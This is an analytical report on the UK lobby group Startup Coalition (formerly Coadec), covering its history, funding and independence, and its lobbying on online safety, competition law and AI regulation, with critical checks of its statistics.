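# Startup Coalition (formerly Coadec) and its lobbying on UK rules for AI, data and online safety

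## What Startup Coalition is, how it works and who pays for it

Startup Coalition is a British group that lobbies ministers, regulators and Parliament on behalf of technology startups and "scaleups", young companies that are past the first stage and growing fast. Mike Butcher, an editor at the technology news site TechCrunch, and Jeff Lynn, co-founder of the online investment platform Seedrs, started it in 2010 as the Coalition for a Digital Economy, or Coadec. It took its present name in June 2023. Dom Hallas is its executive director.

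Much of Startup Coalition's work concerns tax reliefs, visas and investment. It also lobbies on the rules for online services, artificial intelligence, copyright and data, often arguing that costly regulation protects large firms, which can afford to comply, from small ones, which cannot. That argument is more persuasive if the group speaks for small firms, so it matters who belongs to it and who funds it.

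### From volunteers to a professional staff

Coadec's early campaigns were about copyright. Its *Online Infringement of Copyright and the Digital Economy Act 2010* (2010), a response to the communications regulator Ofcom, described the group as an "all-volunteer organisation". The founders registered a company the following April. Complete Music Update's *Coadec calls for Hargreaves recommendations to become law* (2011) reports that in July 2011 Coadec sent an open letter urging ministers to enact the recommendations of the Hargreaves Review, an official study of intellectual property that had proposed looser rules on parody and private copying. Lynn said that failing to act would show the government's support for east London's startups to be "little more than hype".

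By the 2015 general election, Coadec had broader aims. Its election manifesto, which Out-Law News summarised in *Government policy should be to support 'disruptive innovation', says tech start-up body*, asked for "permissionless innovation", meaning that firms should be able to try new ideas on the public without first getting a licence or proving that no harm would follow. Coadec added that it did not want an absence of regulation, and that the state should retrain people whose jobs automation removed.

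Before joining the group, Hallas was a civil servant in the department for Brexit and worked at Bloomberg Philanthropies. In the summer of 2018, under Hallas, Coadec added seven people to its steering board and published "12 Principles for the Digital Charter", a list of startups' priorities for the government's coming rules on platforms, internet safety and data flows. FF News' *Coadec, the Policy Voice of Britain's Tech Startups, Launches '12 Principles'* lists the new board members, none of whom came from Google, Meta or Amazon. They included the founder Euan Blair, the Conservative MEP Syed Kamall, a policy director from the payments firm TransferWise and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute.

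Lynn and Hallas announced the new name at an event with the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, on 12 June 2023, as FinTech Alliance's *Coadec rebrands as the Startup Coalition* (2023) reported the next day. In *Start-ups are at the heart of our growth story*, Lynn said the name changed because startups had spread from a corner of east London into nearly every industry. The group marked the occasion by ranking parliamentary constituencies by their number of tech startups. Eight of the top ten were in London; Manchester Central had 252 and Cambridge 245. The ranking was a shrewd choice because it gives MPs whose constituencies are near the top a local reason to care about startups.

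Specialists have since replaced the volunteers. FounderHub's profile of the group, *Get to know*, lists separate leads for financial technology, immigration and skills, campaigns, and technology regulation. Hallas's deputy, Vinous Ali, is a former political adviser who led domestic policy at techUK, the main trade body for the British technology industry, and then built the technology practice at the consultancy Public First.

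### How it lobbies

The group usually starts by consulting founders and investors, then publishes a report or manifesto, often with a think tank as co-author. Before the 2016 referendum, Coadec found that British startups wanted to stay in the EU, according to ITPro's *UK start-ups want to remain in EU, finds Coadec*, and it has continued to canvass its contacts since. Coadec and The Entrepreneurs Network's *Tech Startup Manifesto 2022* (2022) made sixteen requests of the next prime minister, drawing on conversations and emails with startups. Most were about money, visas and public procurement, but one was for future AI regulation to support startups and another was for online safety rules not to damage them.

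Signatures give such documents some force. The Entrepreneurs Network's *250 British entrepreneurs back Startup Manifesto in open letter* lists the founders of TransferWise, Mumsnet and YO! Sushi among the supporters of an earlier manifesto.

The group then turns to the formal process of making policy and law, which gives outsiders several chances to influence it. In a *consultation*, a department or regulator publishes proposals and invites written comments before it decides. A *white paper* sets out the policy the government means to follow, often ahead of legislation. A *bill* is a draft law, which becomes an Act once Parliament passes it and the monarch assents. The *King's Speech*, which ministers write and the monarch reads at the opening of a parliamentary session, lists the bills the government plans to introduce.

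Startup Coalition's campaign for Smart Data combined a published report, evidence to Parliament and a seat on a government council. Smart Data schemes oblige firms to share a customer's data with other providers when the customer asks, as banks already do under Open Banking. In early 2025 the group published a report with the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, calling on ministers to set up more such schemes. It then submitted written evidence to Parliament supporting the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which contained the powers to create them, and cited its own report. Its policy director, Charlie Mercer, meanwhile sat on the government's Smart Data Council. Hallas sits on two more official bodies, the Digital Economy Council and a trade advisory group for technology and telecoms, according to London Tech Week's *Dom Hallas*.

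Startup Coalition also meets ministers. In *Revealed*, Democracy for Sale counted 24 ministerial meetings with techUK and Startup Coalition between July and December 2024, Labour's first six months in government. Ministers met Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft 90 times in the same period. The figure of 24 combines both lobby groups, so it does not show how many meetings Startup Coalition had. The meetings are evidence that the groups had access to ministers, but they do not show whether the groups changed any decisions.

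Startup Coalition has a newer programme, Pipeline, that goes beyond lobbying. The advertisement for the job of running it, *Head of GovTech and Procurement*, describes a service that introduces startups to government buyers.

### Network, members and money

Startup Coalition often cites the size of its "network" or "community", and the number has grown quickly. In 2022 it was over 2,000 startups. A later submission to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, gave it as over 2,500 "startups and investors". By 2025 it was over 4,000, which the group described to Parliament as startups and investors but to the CMA as startups alone. Some of the growth since 2022 may be due to changes in who is counted.

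None of these documents gives a number of paying members or indicates that the companies in the network vote on the group's positions. The 4,000 in the network could include both founders who have joined a mailing list and founders who pay a yearly subscription. The figure is best read as a measure of how many people the group can reach, and is poor evidence of how many agree with it.

Startup Coalition's legal entity is a small company still registered under its old name. Companies House's *The Coalition for a Digital Economy (Coadec) Ltd*, the entry in the official register, records a private company limited by guarantee, a form common among non-profit bodies, with no shareholders to receive dividends. The entry classes it as both an employers' membership organisation and a political organisation. Endole's *The Coalition For A Digital Economy (Coadec) Ltd*, a summary of the company's filings,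 lists the directors as Lynn, Hallas and an accountant, Pratik Sampat. Lynn is also the company's "person with significant control", the legal term for someone with a large share of the votes or a comparable hold over a company.

In the year to April 2024, Startup Coalition had 11 employees, two more than the year before, and £388,860 in the bank. Its liabilities of £586,170 exceeded its assets of £583,310 by £2,860. It seems to spend roughly what it takes in. The accounts reached the register in September 2025, more than four months after the Companies House due date. A notice of compulsory strike-off, the first step towards removing a company from the register, appeared a few days later and lapsed the next day.

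The group's funding is much harder to trace. The accounts do not give turnover, and neither the official entry nor Endole's summary names a funder. Eleven salaries in central London must cost several hundred thousand pounds a year, but the company's filings do not show whether the money comes from hundreds of startups, a few venture capital firms or a handful of large technology companies. The group's 2025 submissions to Parliament and the CMA state whom it claims to represent but not who finances it, even in their opening paragraphs about the organisation.

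### The charge that it speaks for Google

The oldest complaint against the group is about its funding. The Register, a technology news site, described Coadec in *The Google Review, explained* (2011) as a new lobby group sponsored by Google. The site's 2012 article *Why DOES Google lobby so much?* said that Google had helped to set Coadec up and had sponsored its first campaign, a report on copyright. The article concluded that such groups arguably deserved the name "astroturf", meaning a corporate campaign disguised as a grassroots one.

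The occasion was a startup event that Google sponsored at its London premises, where Coadec ran a session on which policies startups should ask Parliament to change. Butcher declined to tell the site how much Google had put into Coadec, and said the group did not pay him. Lynn replied that the session had been closer to brainstorming than to "actual policy formulation", but did not address Google's funding.

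The article is a polemic, but a source that is not hostile to Google supports part of it. Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also named Google among Coadec's backers, along with venture capitalists, developers and angel investors.

The copyright report is more revealing than the sponsorship because it allows startups' opinions to be compared with Google's interests. Google wanted British law to move towards American "fair use", a flexible doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But The Register found that in the survey behind the report, 66 per cent of small and medium-sized digital firms thought UK copyright fair and 10 per cent did not. Only 7 per cent agreed that it stopped them innovating, while 72 per cent disagreed. According to the site, the published report passed over these figures and focused on interviews with investors and founders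 who wanted change, several of them anonymous.

*SMEs weigh in on Cameron's copyright fight* (Clark, 2011) describes a study that IFF Research carried out for Google. It does not mention Coadec, but the figures match so closely that this is very probably the same survey. More than 60 per cent of the digital firms backed a fair-use rule, and 23 per cent had at some point dropped a product or opportunity because of copyright. According to an IFF director, the firms' answers seemed contradictory because they knew little about the law: most approved of copyright by default, then warmed to fair use once somebody told them what it was.

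The Register left out the findings that helped Coadec's case. Those findings are also less reliable, because people often agree with an idea that an interviewer has just explained to them. When asked simply about changing copyright law, 30 per cent were in favour and 29 per cent against. A lobby group could fairly have told ministers that a minority of digital firms had a real problem, but not that the sector was united behind reform.

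The evidence so far is more than a decade old, but the CMA's inquiry into cloud computing, a market that Amazon and Microsoft lead, provides more recent evidence on the group's independence. The group opposed any limit on the discounts and free credits that cloud providers offer, calling such limits "highly uncompetitive". It cited an Accenture study hosted on Amazon's website to show the value of the cloud. Startup Coalition (2025) repeated the objection and asked the CMA to avoid damaging the case for investment in British computing capacity, much of which it expected the largest cloud companies to build. This position serves Amazon, but it also serves startups, which want cheap computing, so it doesn't show whether funders influenced the group.

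The useful cases are those where the interests diverge. In the same response, the group welcomed the CMA's concern about software licensing and about technical barriers that stop customers switching provider. Microsoft was the main target of the licensing complaint, which counts against the idea that Startup Coalition defends every large technology firm. It is weaker evidence against the charge about Google, because Google was also complaining about Microsoft's licences. The group's support for Smart Data more clearly favours newcomers over established firms, but those firms are mostly banks, pension providers and energy suppliers.

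Some of the staff have worked for bodies close to the largest companies. Kir Nuthi, the head of tech regulation, previously worked at NetChoice, an American trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, according to FounderHub's profile. People in lobbying change jobs often, so a past job is weak evidence of anyone's present loyalties. The record does show that Google backed Coadec in its early years. The company accounts don't list donors and amounts, so they don't show whether Google or its peers fund the group today.

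### What it claims to have won

Startup Coalition regularly claims a part in three government decisions: the Future Fund, which lent to startups during the pandemic if private investors matched the money; the Scale-up visa, for skilled workers joining fast-growing firms; and the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm in March 2023. The claim is stronger in some documents than in others. Lynn wrote of "influence". In the evidence to Parliament, the group is described as "instrumental in building proactive coalitions" around the three. According to FounderHub's profile, it had a hand in the "design and establishment" of the Future Fund.

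All these claims come from the group itself. It is easy to believe that it organised founders and investors and put their case to ministers, since that is its job. Showing that it changed the decisions would take more evidence. In the case of the bank, founders and investors across the industry were pressing the Treasury during the same weekend. The group's word "bailout" also overstates the government's role, because HSBC bought the bank for £1 and no public money was used.

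By Coadec's own account, the Scale-up visa was at best a partial success. Coadec complained in its 2022 manifesto that the visa involved as much red tape as the Skilled Worker visa, whose problems it was supposed to let startups avoid. A year later, Lynn listed its creation as an achievement in a column.

A less famous claim of influence is more specific and has better evidence. The Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme gives tax relief to people who invest in very young companies. In 2022, Coadec and The Entrepreneurs Network asked for the limits to rise to £250,000 for each company and £200,000 for each investor, and for companies to qualify until they had traded for three years instead of two. The government adopted all three figures from April 2023. The match does not prove that the lobbying caused the change, as ministers may have got the same numbers from elsewhere.

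The group has lost campaigns too. In November 2022 it organised a letter from more than 60 founders asking ministers to keep funding Tech Nation, which supported startups and helped foreign specialists get visas (Tech.eu, *UK founders probe government's plans to reform startup services*, 2022). The £12 million grant went to Barclays, and within months Tech Nation announced it would close.

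## Online safety and competition law

Coadec's central argument against the Online Safety Bill was that costly rules shield large established firms from competition by startups. Competition law is harder for Startup Coalition because the group wants startups to take business from the largest firms, but also wants those firms to be able to buy startups.

### How costly rules could help large firms

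In April 2019 the government published its online harms white paper, which led to the Online Safety Act. Coadec responded the same week with a column in the newspaper City AM, *Facebook and the tech giants are welcoming government regulation*. It argued that the plan covered the whole internet, not only social media, and included harms that are hard to define, such as misinformation and bullying. Firms need staff and lawyers to work out what such broad, vague duties require, and the largest firms have the most of both. Coadec concluded that the law would entrench the companies ministers wanted to discipline.

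The argument depends on Coadec's unstated assumption that much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose reading the rules and writing a risk assessment costs £5,000. That is 5 per cent of a year's revenue for a firm earning £100,000, but 0.05 per cent for one earning £10 million. Costs that rise with the number of users or posts, such as moderators' wages, don't favour large firms in the same way.

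Coadec's first piece of evidence was Facebook's behaviour. Mark Zuckerberg had just called for regulation in The Washington Post, and Coadec accused the company of building a "regulatory moat". Facebook later told Parliament that it had supported the government's work on the plan through written submissions and meetings with ministers. That support would fit with the rules suiting Facebook, but a company that expects regulation anyway also has good reason to cooperate and try to shape it, even if the rules will cost it money.

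Coadec also cited its own research from 2018, in which 86 per cent of British investors said policies aimed at tech giants could hit startups harder. This was probably the survey described in ITPro's *Digital tax levy and Brexit will 'force tech investment overseas'*. Coadec and Allied for Startups, an international network it belongs to, questioned 185 investors in the UK, France, Germany and Ireland that August and September. Of the British investors, 71 per cent thought a tax on digital firms' turnover would drive entrepreneurs abroad.

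The word "could" weakens the 86 per cent figure, since an investor who saw only a one-in-ten risk could truthfully agree. The finding on tax is weakened by its timing, because the investors answered before the chancellor announced the details in his autumn Budget. The tax applied only to groups with more than £500 million in worldwide revenue from the services it covered, and almost no startup comes near that threshold.

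### The claim that small platforms would pay 90 to 180 times more

By 2022 the white paper had become a bill. In their manifesto, Coadec and The Entrepreneurs Network called the bill "ruinously expensive" and one of the greatest threats to Britain's digital economy, and warned that recent amendments endangered private messaging. The manifesto has February 2022 on its cover, but it almost certainly dates from the end of that summer's Conservative leadership contest or later, because it cites a government factsheet from August and addresses "the next Prime Minister".

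Coadec and its co-authors claimed in the manifesto that, by the government's estimate, startups and smaller platforms would face "relative compliance costs" 90 to 180 times those of big incumbents. They gave no reference for the figure and didn't explain what the costs were relative to.

They attributed the ratio to the impact assessment, in which a department estimates what a law will cost. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published a draft, *The Online Safety Bill* (2021), and a final version, *The Online Safety Bill* (2022). Neither version's breakdown of costs by size of firm contains the ratio, but comparing the costs in the final breakdown with revenue can produce a very similar one.

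As an example, a micro business (fewer than ten staff) might earn £500,000 a year and a large business £50 million. These revenues are invented, but the compliance costs come from DCMS.

| Situation | Micro business | Large business | Micro burden as a multiple of large burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, has to start assessing risks | £5,959 (1.19% of revenue) | £6,623 (0.013%) | 90 |
| Low risk, already assesses risks | £114 (0.023%) | £779 (0.0016%) | 15 |
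| Medium risk, has to start assessing risks; the large firm also adds moderation | £5,959 (1.19%) | £4.0 million (8%) | 0.15 |

In the first row, doubling the large firm's revenue to £100 million raises the multiple to 180. The two firms' costs in that row are nearly equal in pounds, so the multiple mostly reflects the difference in their revenues. The case is also unusual, because DCMS expected only 2.5 per cent of firms to face the extra cost of starting risk assessments. In the last row, the large firm pays more than the small one even as a share of revenue, though DCMS thought only about one in ten larger medium-risk firms would need to add moderation.

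Coadec's claim doesn't mean that a startup would spend 90 times as much money as Google, whether Coadec compared costs with revenue or with another measure, such as user numbers. DCMS expected large businesses to bear 69 per cent of the total cost and micro businesses 3 per cent, although micro businesses made up four-fifths of the firms covered.

Coadec's broader point is better supported than its number. DCMS accepted that Facebook would absorb the cost of compliance far more easily than a much smaller social network with the same duties, and that the bill might therefore reduce small platforms' ability to compete. It added that a fast-growing platform could become high-risk before it had the money to comply. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2022), which reviews impact assessments for the government, rated the analysis of small firms as strong.

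People outside the startup lobby had the same worry. Gill Whitehead, who led a joint forum of digital regulators, warned that compliance costs might be prohibitive for smaller firms (UKTN, *Head of UK tech regulator forum warns Online Safety Bill could hurt*, 2022). Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist content, expected platforms to find many of the duties "nigh on impossible" to handle (*Statement on the UK's Online Safety Bill*, 2021).

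Coadec's estimate of how many firms the law would cover was less reliable. Annabel Denham reported in The Spectator that Coadec had warned 290,000 businesses would be in scope if ministers accepted a parliamentary committee's proposal to widen the bill to services likely to be used by children. DCMS's central estimate for its own, narrower bill was about 25,000, with an upper limit of 139,000. The DCMS estimate was also shaky, because researchers had gone through a list of businesses and judged by hand which ones the bill might cover.

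### The case for regulating small services

Supporters of the law mainly replied that a service's size is a poor guide to its danger. DCMS used this argument when it declined to exempt small firms. It cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them taken down, which reported that 87 per cent of the content it removed came from small and medium-sized sites. Police and charities regularly found abusers on small chat forums and livestreaming apps, and supporters of Islamic State used Twitter to post links to smaller platforms where they could exchange material more easily. Exempting small firms would have shown offenders which services to use.

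Coadec feared that the Online Safety Bill would treat small firms too much like Facebook, but some campaigners thought it was already too soft on small services. In *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill*, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023) objected that the bill gave the toughest duties to the largest platforms and left the risks from small, harmful ones unaddressed.

The 87 per cent figure shows where illegal content is found, which is a strong argument against a blanket exemption, but it doesn't show how many small services host that content. Of the roughly 21,500 small and micro businesses in scope, DCMS put only about 120 in its high-risk group. A high-risk firm with 10 to 49 staff might face costs of nearly £58,000, which could put a young company out of business. But it's hard to justify letting a service used by abusers avoid safety measures because it can't afford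 them.

The two sides could in principle agree on duties that depend on risk instead of size. They would still disagree about the thousands of harmless services that have to spend time and money proving it. DCMS thought those costs were small, while Coadec thought they were ruinous. However, Coadec's manifesto didn't identify which duties low-risk startups should be spared.

### Costs and closures

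The government later paid for a more detailed study of costs, Revealing Reality's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024), which drew on interviews with ten online firms in spring 2023, before the bill became law. Most expected to spend little extra because they already moderated content and published terms of service. The study is weak evidence about startups because nine of the ten firms were medium-sized or large, the researchers left out the lowest-risk services, and most of the 69 firms they approached did not take part.

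The tenth firm described itself as a startup. It estimated that a risk assessment would take one employee a week and cost £1,500, about a quarter of DCMS's figure, but its estimate left out the cost of keeping the assessment up to date. The firm was more concerned about the employee losing a week of looking for new business.

After the bill passed, DSIT estimated in its updated impact assessment, *Online Safety Act*, that the law would cover its costs if it prevented 1.3 per cent of online harms. That low threshold makes a good case for the Act as a whole, but it doesn't answer Coadec's objection, because a law can benefit the country overall while driving small competitors out of a market.

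The best evidence for the objection comes from *Free expression online*, by the digital rights group Open Rights Group. It describes small, low-risk community sites that have closed, blocked British visitors or moved onto larger commercial platforms because of the Act. When a forum moves to a large platform, an incumbent gains users, as Coadec predicted. The group makes the wider argument in *Online Safety Act Entrenches Big Tech Market Dominance, New Report Finds*.

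Open Rights Group campaigns against much of the Act, and a list of affected sites doesn't show what share of small services has closed. Many of the sites are run by volunteers, so their closure is a loss to users but weak evidence of whether new companies can still raise money and grow.

Since then, regulators have turned more attention to children's access. *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a timeline by the law firm Reed Smith, records that on 29 October 2026 Ofcom published recommendations on how social media firms can tell whether a user is 16 or over. The incumbent-protection argument applies only partly to age checks, because suppliers charge for each one. A large gaming company told Revealing Reality that a supplier had quoted it 10p per user. At 16,000 sign-ups a day, that comes to £1,600 a day, and checking its 350 million existing accounts would cost £35 million. A small service would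 pay far less. But the company also expected installation to take four or five developers two or three months, a fixed cost that is much harder on a startup.

Coadec made its objections before Ofcom had written any rules under the Act, so they aren't evidence of what Startup Coalition thinks of age checks for under-16s.

### Takeovers and the 2021 investor survey

On competition law, the group has generally welcomed curbs on how incumbents behave but resisted tighter control of takeovers. In 2019, an official review of digital competition led by the economist Jason Furman recommended a new regulator for the largest platforms. The government set up the Digital Markets Unit inside the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in April 2021, and the CMA asked for stronger powers over mergers.

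City AM's *Over half of UK tech investors ready to pull capital* explains that the CMA could at the time block a deal if it was more likely than not to reduce competition substantially. Under the proposed test, a "realistic prospect" of such harm would be enough. Coadec complained that this went further than Furman's panel, which had suggested a "balance of harms" test that would weigh both the likelihood and the size of the harm.

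Suppose a tech giant wants to buy a startup that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a serious rival. The existing test would allow the deal because that chance is below half, but the CMA could block it under its own proposal because 30 per cent is a realistic prospect. Furman's test also weighs the size of the possible harm and benefit. If losing the rival would cost consumers £100 million, the expected harm is £30 million. If the deal would bring £20 million in benefits where the startup would not have become a rival, the expected benefit is 70 per cent of that, or £14 million, so the regulator should block the deal. If losing the rival would cost consumers only £30 million, the expected harm falls to £9 million and the deal should go ahead.

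Coadec surveyed investors to show what a stricter test would do. Half said they would significantly reduce their investment in British startups if their ability to sell their stakes was restricted. A further 23 per cent said they would stop investing altogether in British startups. Coadec estimated that venture capital could fall by £2.2 billion and economic growth by up to £770 million.

The sample was small. Growth Business' *Half of VCs will slash investment if Government clamps down on takeovers* reports about 50 venture capital firms. Mammoth Times' *As UK Gov reaches out to tech, investors threaten to ‘pull capital’* reports over 50 and gives the second result as 22.5 per cent. Nine out of 40 investors is 22.5 per cent, but no whole number out of 50 to 60 is, so some may have skipped the question. The national estimate of £2.2 billion may therefore rest on what a few dozen people said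 they would do.

A bigger problem is that the question put to investors covered restrictions on exits in general, while the CMA described the new regime as one for "the most powerful digital firms". An investor who would leave Britain if selling companies became difficult might stay if Google could no longer buy a few of them. The respondents also had a financial interest in the answer, since venture capitalists make their money by selling stakes. So did Lynn, who chaired both Coadec and Seedrs. Seedrs had abandoned a merger that March during a CMA investigation, and he told the Sunday Times that he wouldn't care to repeat the experience.

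The CMA replied that it had blocked fewer than 2 per cent of the deals it initially looked at the year before. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, also disagreed, citing Furman's finding that regulators had blocked none of the big tech acquisitions his panel studied. These are good reasons to doubt that investors were about to leave, although counting blocked deals misses those that companies drop during an investigation, as Seedrs did, and those they never propose.

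The survey is more useful on how well regulators understand startups, because investors deal with regulators and can judge them, although the sample is no larger for this question. Sixty per cent of the investors thought regulators had only a basic understanding of startups, and 22 per cent thought they had none.

### The digital markets bill

When ministers introduced the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill in April 2023, Lynn wrote that he was "encouraged". The bill would let the CMA give "strategic market status" to firms with lasting power in a digital market and impose rules on their conduct. In written evidence to MPs, Startup Coalition supported this aim and asked for changes to the rules on deals.

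Firms with the new status would have to report any deal that gave them 15 per cent or more of another company's shares or votes. The group wanted the threshold raised to 25 per cent, as in national security law, so that ordinary venture investments wouldn't be caught. Under its proposal, Amazon wouldn't have had to report a deal like its investment in Deliveroo, a stake of about 16 per cent that the CMA spent more than a year examining.

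Startup Coalition also wanted the bill to protect more small mergers, because it thought the £10 million revenue limit was too low. It worried that the CMA could define a market so narrowly that two modest companies appeared to dominate it. Its example was the merger between Seedrs and Crowdcube, the two leading British sites for equity crowdfunding, where members of the public buy small stakes in startups. The CMA was concerned that the merged firm would dominate crowdfunding, but the companies saw themselves as competing with angel investors and venture capital funds, which are far larger.

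The objection is reasonable, since a merger's effect depends heavily on how the market is defined. But the group didn't tell MPs that its own chair had co-founded Seedrs. Lynn acknowledged the connection in his foreword to Hallas and de Coverly Veale's *A New Lens for Digital Competition Policy* (2023), the group's report on the bill.

The outcome is also some evidence against the fear that merger control closes off exits. After the investigation stopped one sale of Seedrs, its owners sold it to the American firm Republic for $100 million. Crowdcube raised more money, and British startups still had two crowdfunding sites to choose from.

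The evidence didn't mention AI, so it doesn't show what the group thinks of partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. But those deals raise the same question of when a large company's investment in a young one begins to amount to control.

### Buying the competition

New challengers to the tech giants would have less money if acquisitions became impossible. This is Startup Coalition's answer to the charge that it wants the giants to have rivals and also wants them to be able to buy those rivals. Investors fund risky companies because they hope to sell them later, and few companies ever reach the stock market. In the United States in 2018, according to Growth Business, 799 venture-backed companies were bought and 85 went public. CCIA's *Study Finds Europe’s Digital Regulation Targeting the U.S. Didn’t Help Europe Gain* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 2,276 European companies between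 2015 and 2024: 70 per cent were bought, 6 per cent went public and 24 per cent closed.

CCIA is a trade association for large technology firms, but its figures are plausible. They don't settle the argument, because they cover purchases by every kind of buyer, and stricter rules for a few very large firms would leave most of those buyers free to bid. The rules would do serious damage only if those firms made a large share of the purchases, or paid so much more than other buyers that investors depended on them, and Coadec's survey didn't cover either point.

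Takeovers by dominant platforms can also discourage investment in startups. If customers expect a platform to buy and absorb a new service, they have less reason to switch to it early. The startup then grows more slowly and attracts less investment, an effect economists call a "kill zone". CCIA's researchers found no kill zone in Europe, but economists still disagree about how common the effect is.

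The group's position is strongest on mergers between challengers, such as Seedrs and Crowdcube, which might create a company able to compete with much larger ones. It is weakest when a dominant firm buys a startup that might have replaced it, because investors get their exit but the public loses the kind of competitor Coadec said in 2019 it wanted.

ITPro's *Competition regulator "killing" UK startups with last-minute interventions* describes a letter to Sunak in which Coadec objected to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) intervening late in deals such as the merger of Just Eat and Takeaway.com. The CMA replied that too little enforcement in digital markets can also harm consumers. *The King's Speech*, Hallas's 2026 guide to the government's plans, welcomed a Competition Reform Bill intended to speed up merger decisions. A faster decision helps a startup even when the deal is blocked,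 because the startup can look for another buyer before its money runs out.

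## Whether Britain should legislate for advanced AI

Startup Coalition has criticised the EU's approach to AI regulation and praised Britain's lighter one. Many British politicians want a narrower law that would cover only the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A handful of companies build those models, while most AI startups build products on top of them. Startup Coalition does not seem to have taken a public position on such a law.

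### Objections to the EU's draft law

Coadec set out its worries about AI rules in 2022, when the EU was still drafting its AI Act. The draft classified AI systems by their use, so software that ranked job applicants or assessed people's credit would be "high-risk" whoever made it. A five-person startup selling a CV-sorting tool would have much the same duties as Microsoft.

In their manifesto, Coadec and The Entrepreneurs Network reported that startups expected the EU's rules to be impractical and hard to follow. Startups considered one requirement, that datasets be free of errors, technically unfeasible. For example, a firm with a million old CVs can't check every date and job title. The two groups also complained that the high-risk category was "incredibly broad" and that the EU could change it without passing a new law. A startup in that category would have to assess risks, keep logs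 and show a regulator that its system complied before selling it.

EU legislators largely accepted the point about errors, and the final Act requires data to be error-free only "to the best extent possible". The manifesto was less accurate about approval before sale. Under the draft, most makers of high-risk software would have checked their own compliance, and outside bodies would mainly have checked biometric identification and products that already needed outside approval, such as medical devices. The manifesto also omits how many startups were surveyed and how many shared each worry.

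Few of these objections apply to a frontier law, which would cover developers based on what their models can do or how much computing power was used to train them. The CV startup would have no duties under such a law unless it trained a frontier model itself.

### The Dangerous Dogs Act comparison

In autumn 2023, as the Online Safety Bill was about to become law, Hallas warned ministers not to repeat the experience with AI. Hallas's column, *AI rules cannot mimic the chaos of trying to legislate away online harm*, compared the bill to the Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, which banned certain types of dog after a series of attacks and is now often cited in Britain as an example of badly made law.

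Hallas's first lesson was about scope, because a bill with "online safety" in its name had attracted all kinds of complaints about the internet, including ticket touting and photoshopped pictures. He expected an AI bill to have the same problem, because "there is not one artificial intelligence" any more than there is one technology in a car. He also wanted politicians to admit trade-offs. In the argument over encryption, he wrote, companies denied that private spaces create risks, campaigners denied that encryption matters, and the government denied that it had to choose between them.

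His last lesson was about enforcement. He said Britain's code on children's data had led large companies to change their policies but had confused smaller ones, and that regulators had hardly enforced it. He added that almost half of crime was online, but only a fraction of the policing budget went towards tackling it.

The column is sometimes scathing, but it doesn't oppose an AI law. Hallas wrote of "when we come to legislate" and called the government's work on AI so far "laudable and thoughtful". His advice on scope could support a law on frontier AI, though he didn't draw that conclusion himself. A bill about a few developers and a few named dangers would have less room for everyone else's complaints.

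### Support for leaving AI to existing regulators

From its March 2023 white paper onwards, the Conservative government's policy was to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, such as health or finance. In February 2024 ministers confirmed this approach and promised £10 million to train regulators. They also said for the first time that developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI systems" might face "targeted binding requirements".

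Kir Nuthi of Startup Coalition welcomed the plan in Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024), praising its focus on regulators' capacity, international coordination and lower barriers to research. Her quoted comment doesn't mention the binding requirements, but Sifted may have shortened it, so it isn't evidence that Startup Coalition supported or opposed them. Sifted named one British startup, Stability AI, among the few companies the requirements might cover. Stability AI's chief executive didn't comment specifically on them either.

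The group's 2024 manifesto took the same position. It described Britain's approach to AI regulation as "balanced and pragmatic" and asked for more help with talent, cloud computing and AI adoption, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Startup Coalition publishes manifesto*.

### What it asked for instead

*The UK's AI Startup Roadmap* (2023) is Startup Coalition's fullest statement of what AI companies need. The group wrote it with two think tanks, the Tony Blair Institute and Onward. They spent three months talking to founders (more than 50, according to the Tony Blair Institute) and published the results days before the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

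The founders' main concern was raising money. They also struggled to match American salaries and wanted cheaper "compute", the processing power used to train and run models. Britain had fallen from third in the world for computing capacity in 2005 to tenth in 2022. Three of the Roadmap's 13 recommendations were about investment, four about visas and university spinouts, and two about compute.

The other four were about regulation. Simpson's summary, also titled *The UK's AI Startup Roadmap*, lists them as better-resourced regulators, guidance on how existing law applies to AI, compatible rules among like-minded countries, and faster work on sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. None of the four is a call for a frontier law, and none would rule one out.

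Founders feared that the government's attention to safety would lead to over-regulation that might "stifle the sector". Their most specific worry was that regulators might insist on explainability, the ability to show how a model reached its answer, which could force firms to use simpler and less accurate models. But Hallas called the government's safety work "vital" when the Roadmap came out, so the group was not publicly opposed to safety policy as such. The founders' priorities are weak evidence about whether the public needs protection, because people asked what holds their business back will naturally talk about money and staff.

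The group later turned to the Regulatory Innovation Office, which Labour created in October 2024 to help new technologies through the regulatory system. In *A pro-innovation Regulatory Innovation Office*, Ali and Nuthi asked ministers to place the office above other regulators and give it the power to "direct and guide" them towards innovation and growth. Under their proposal, the office would audit regulators on measures such as approval times, run a £25 million fund and act as a single point of contact for startups.

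Many founders don't know which regulator to approach, so a single point of contact would help. The rest of the plan is harder to defend. Ali and Nuthi wanted regulators to keep their "full independence", which is difficult if another office can direct them. Approval time alone is also a poor measure, because a regulator can shorten it by checking less.

### The Action Plan and the AI Index

In January 2025 the government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, with 50 recommendations for expanding the AI industry and the use of AI. Startup Coalition does not appear to have responded separately, though its later requests overlap with the Plan. Both favour AI Growth Zones, where data centres get planning permission and power more easily, and a larger AI Research Resource, which is a public computing service. The Plan also called Britain's regulation "proportionate" and "flexible", much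 as the group had done. The Plan's copyright proposals were more contentious.

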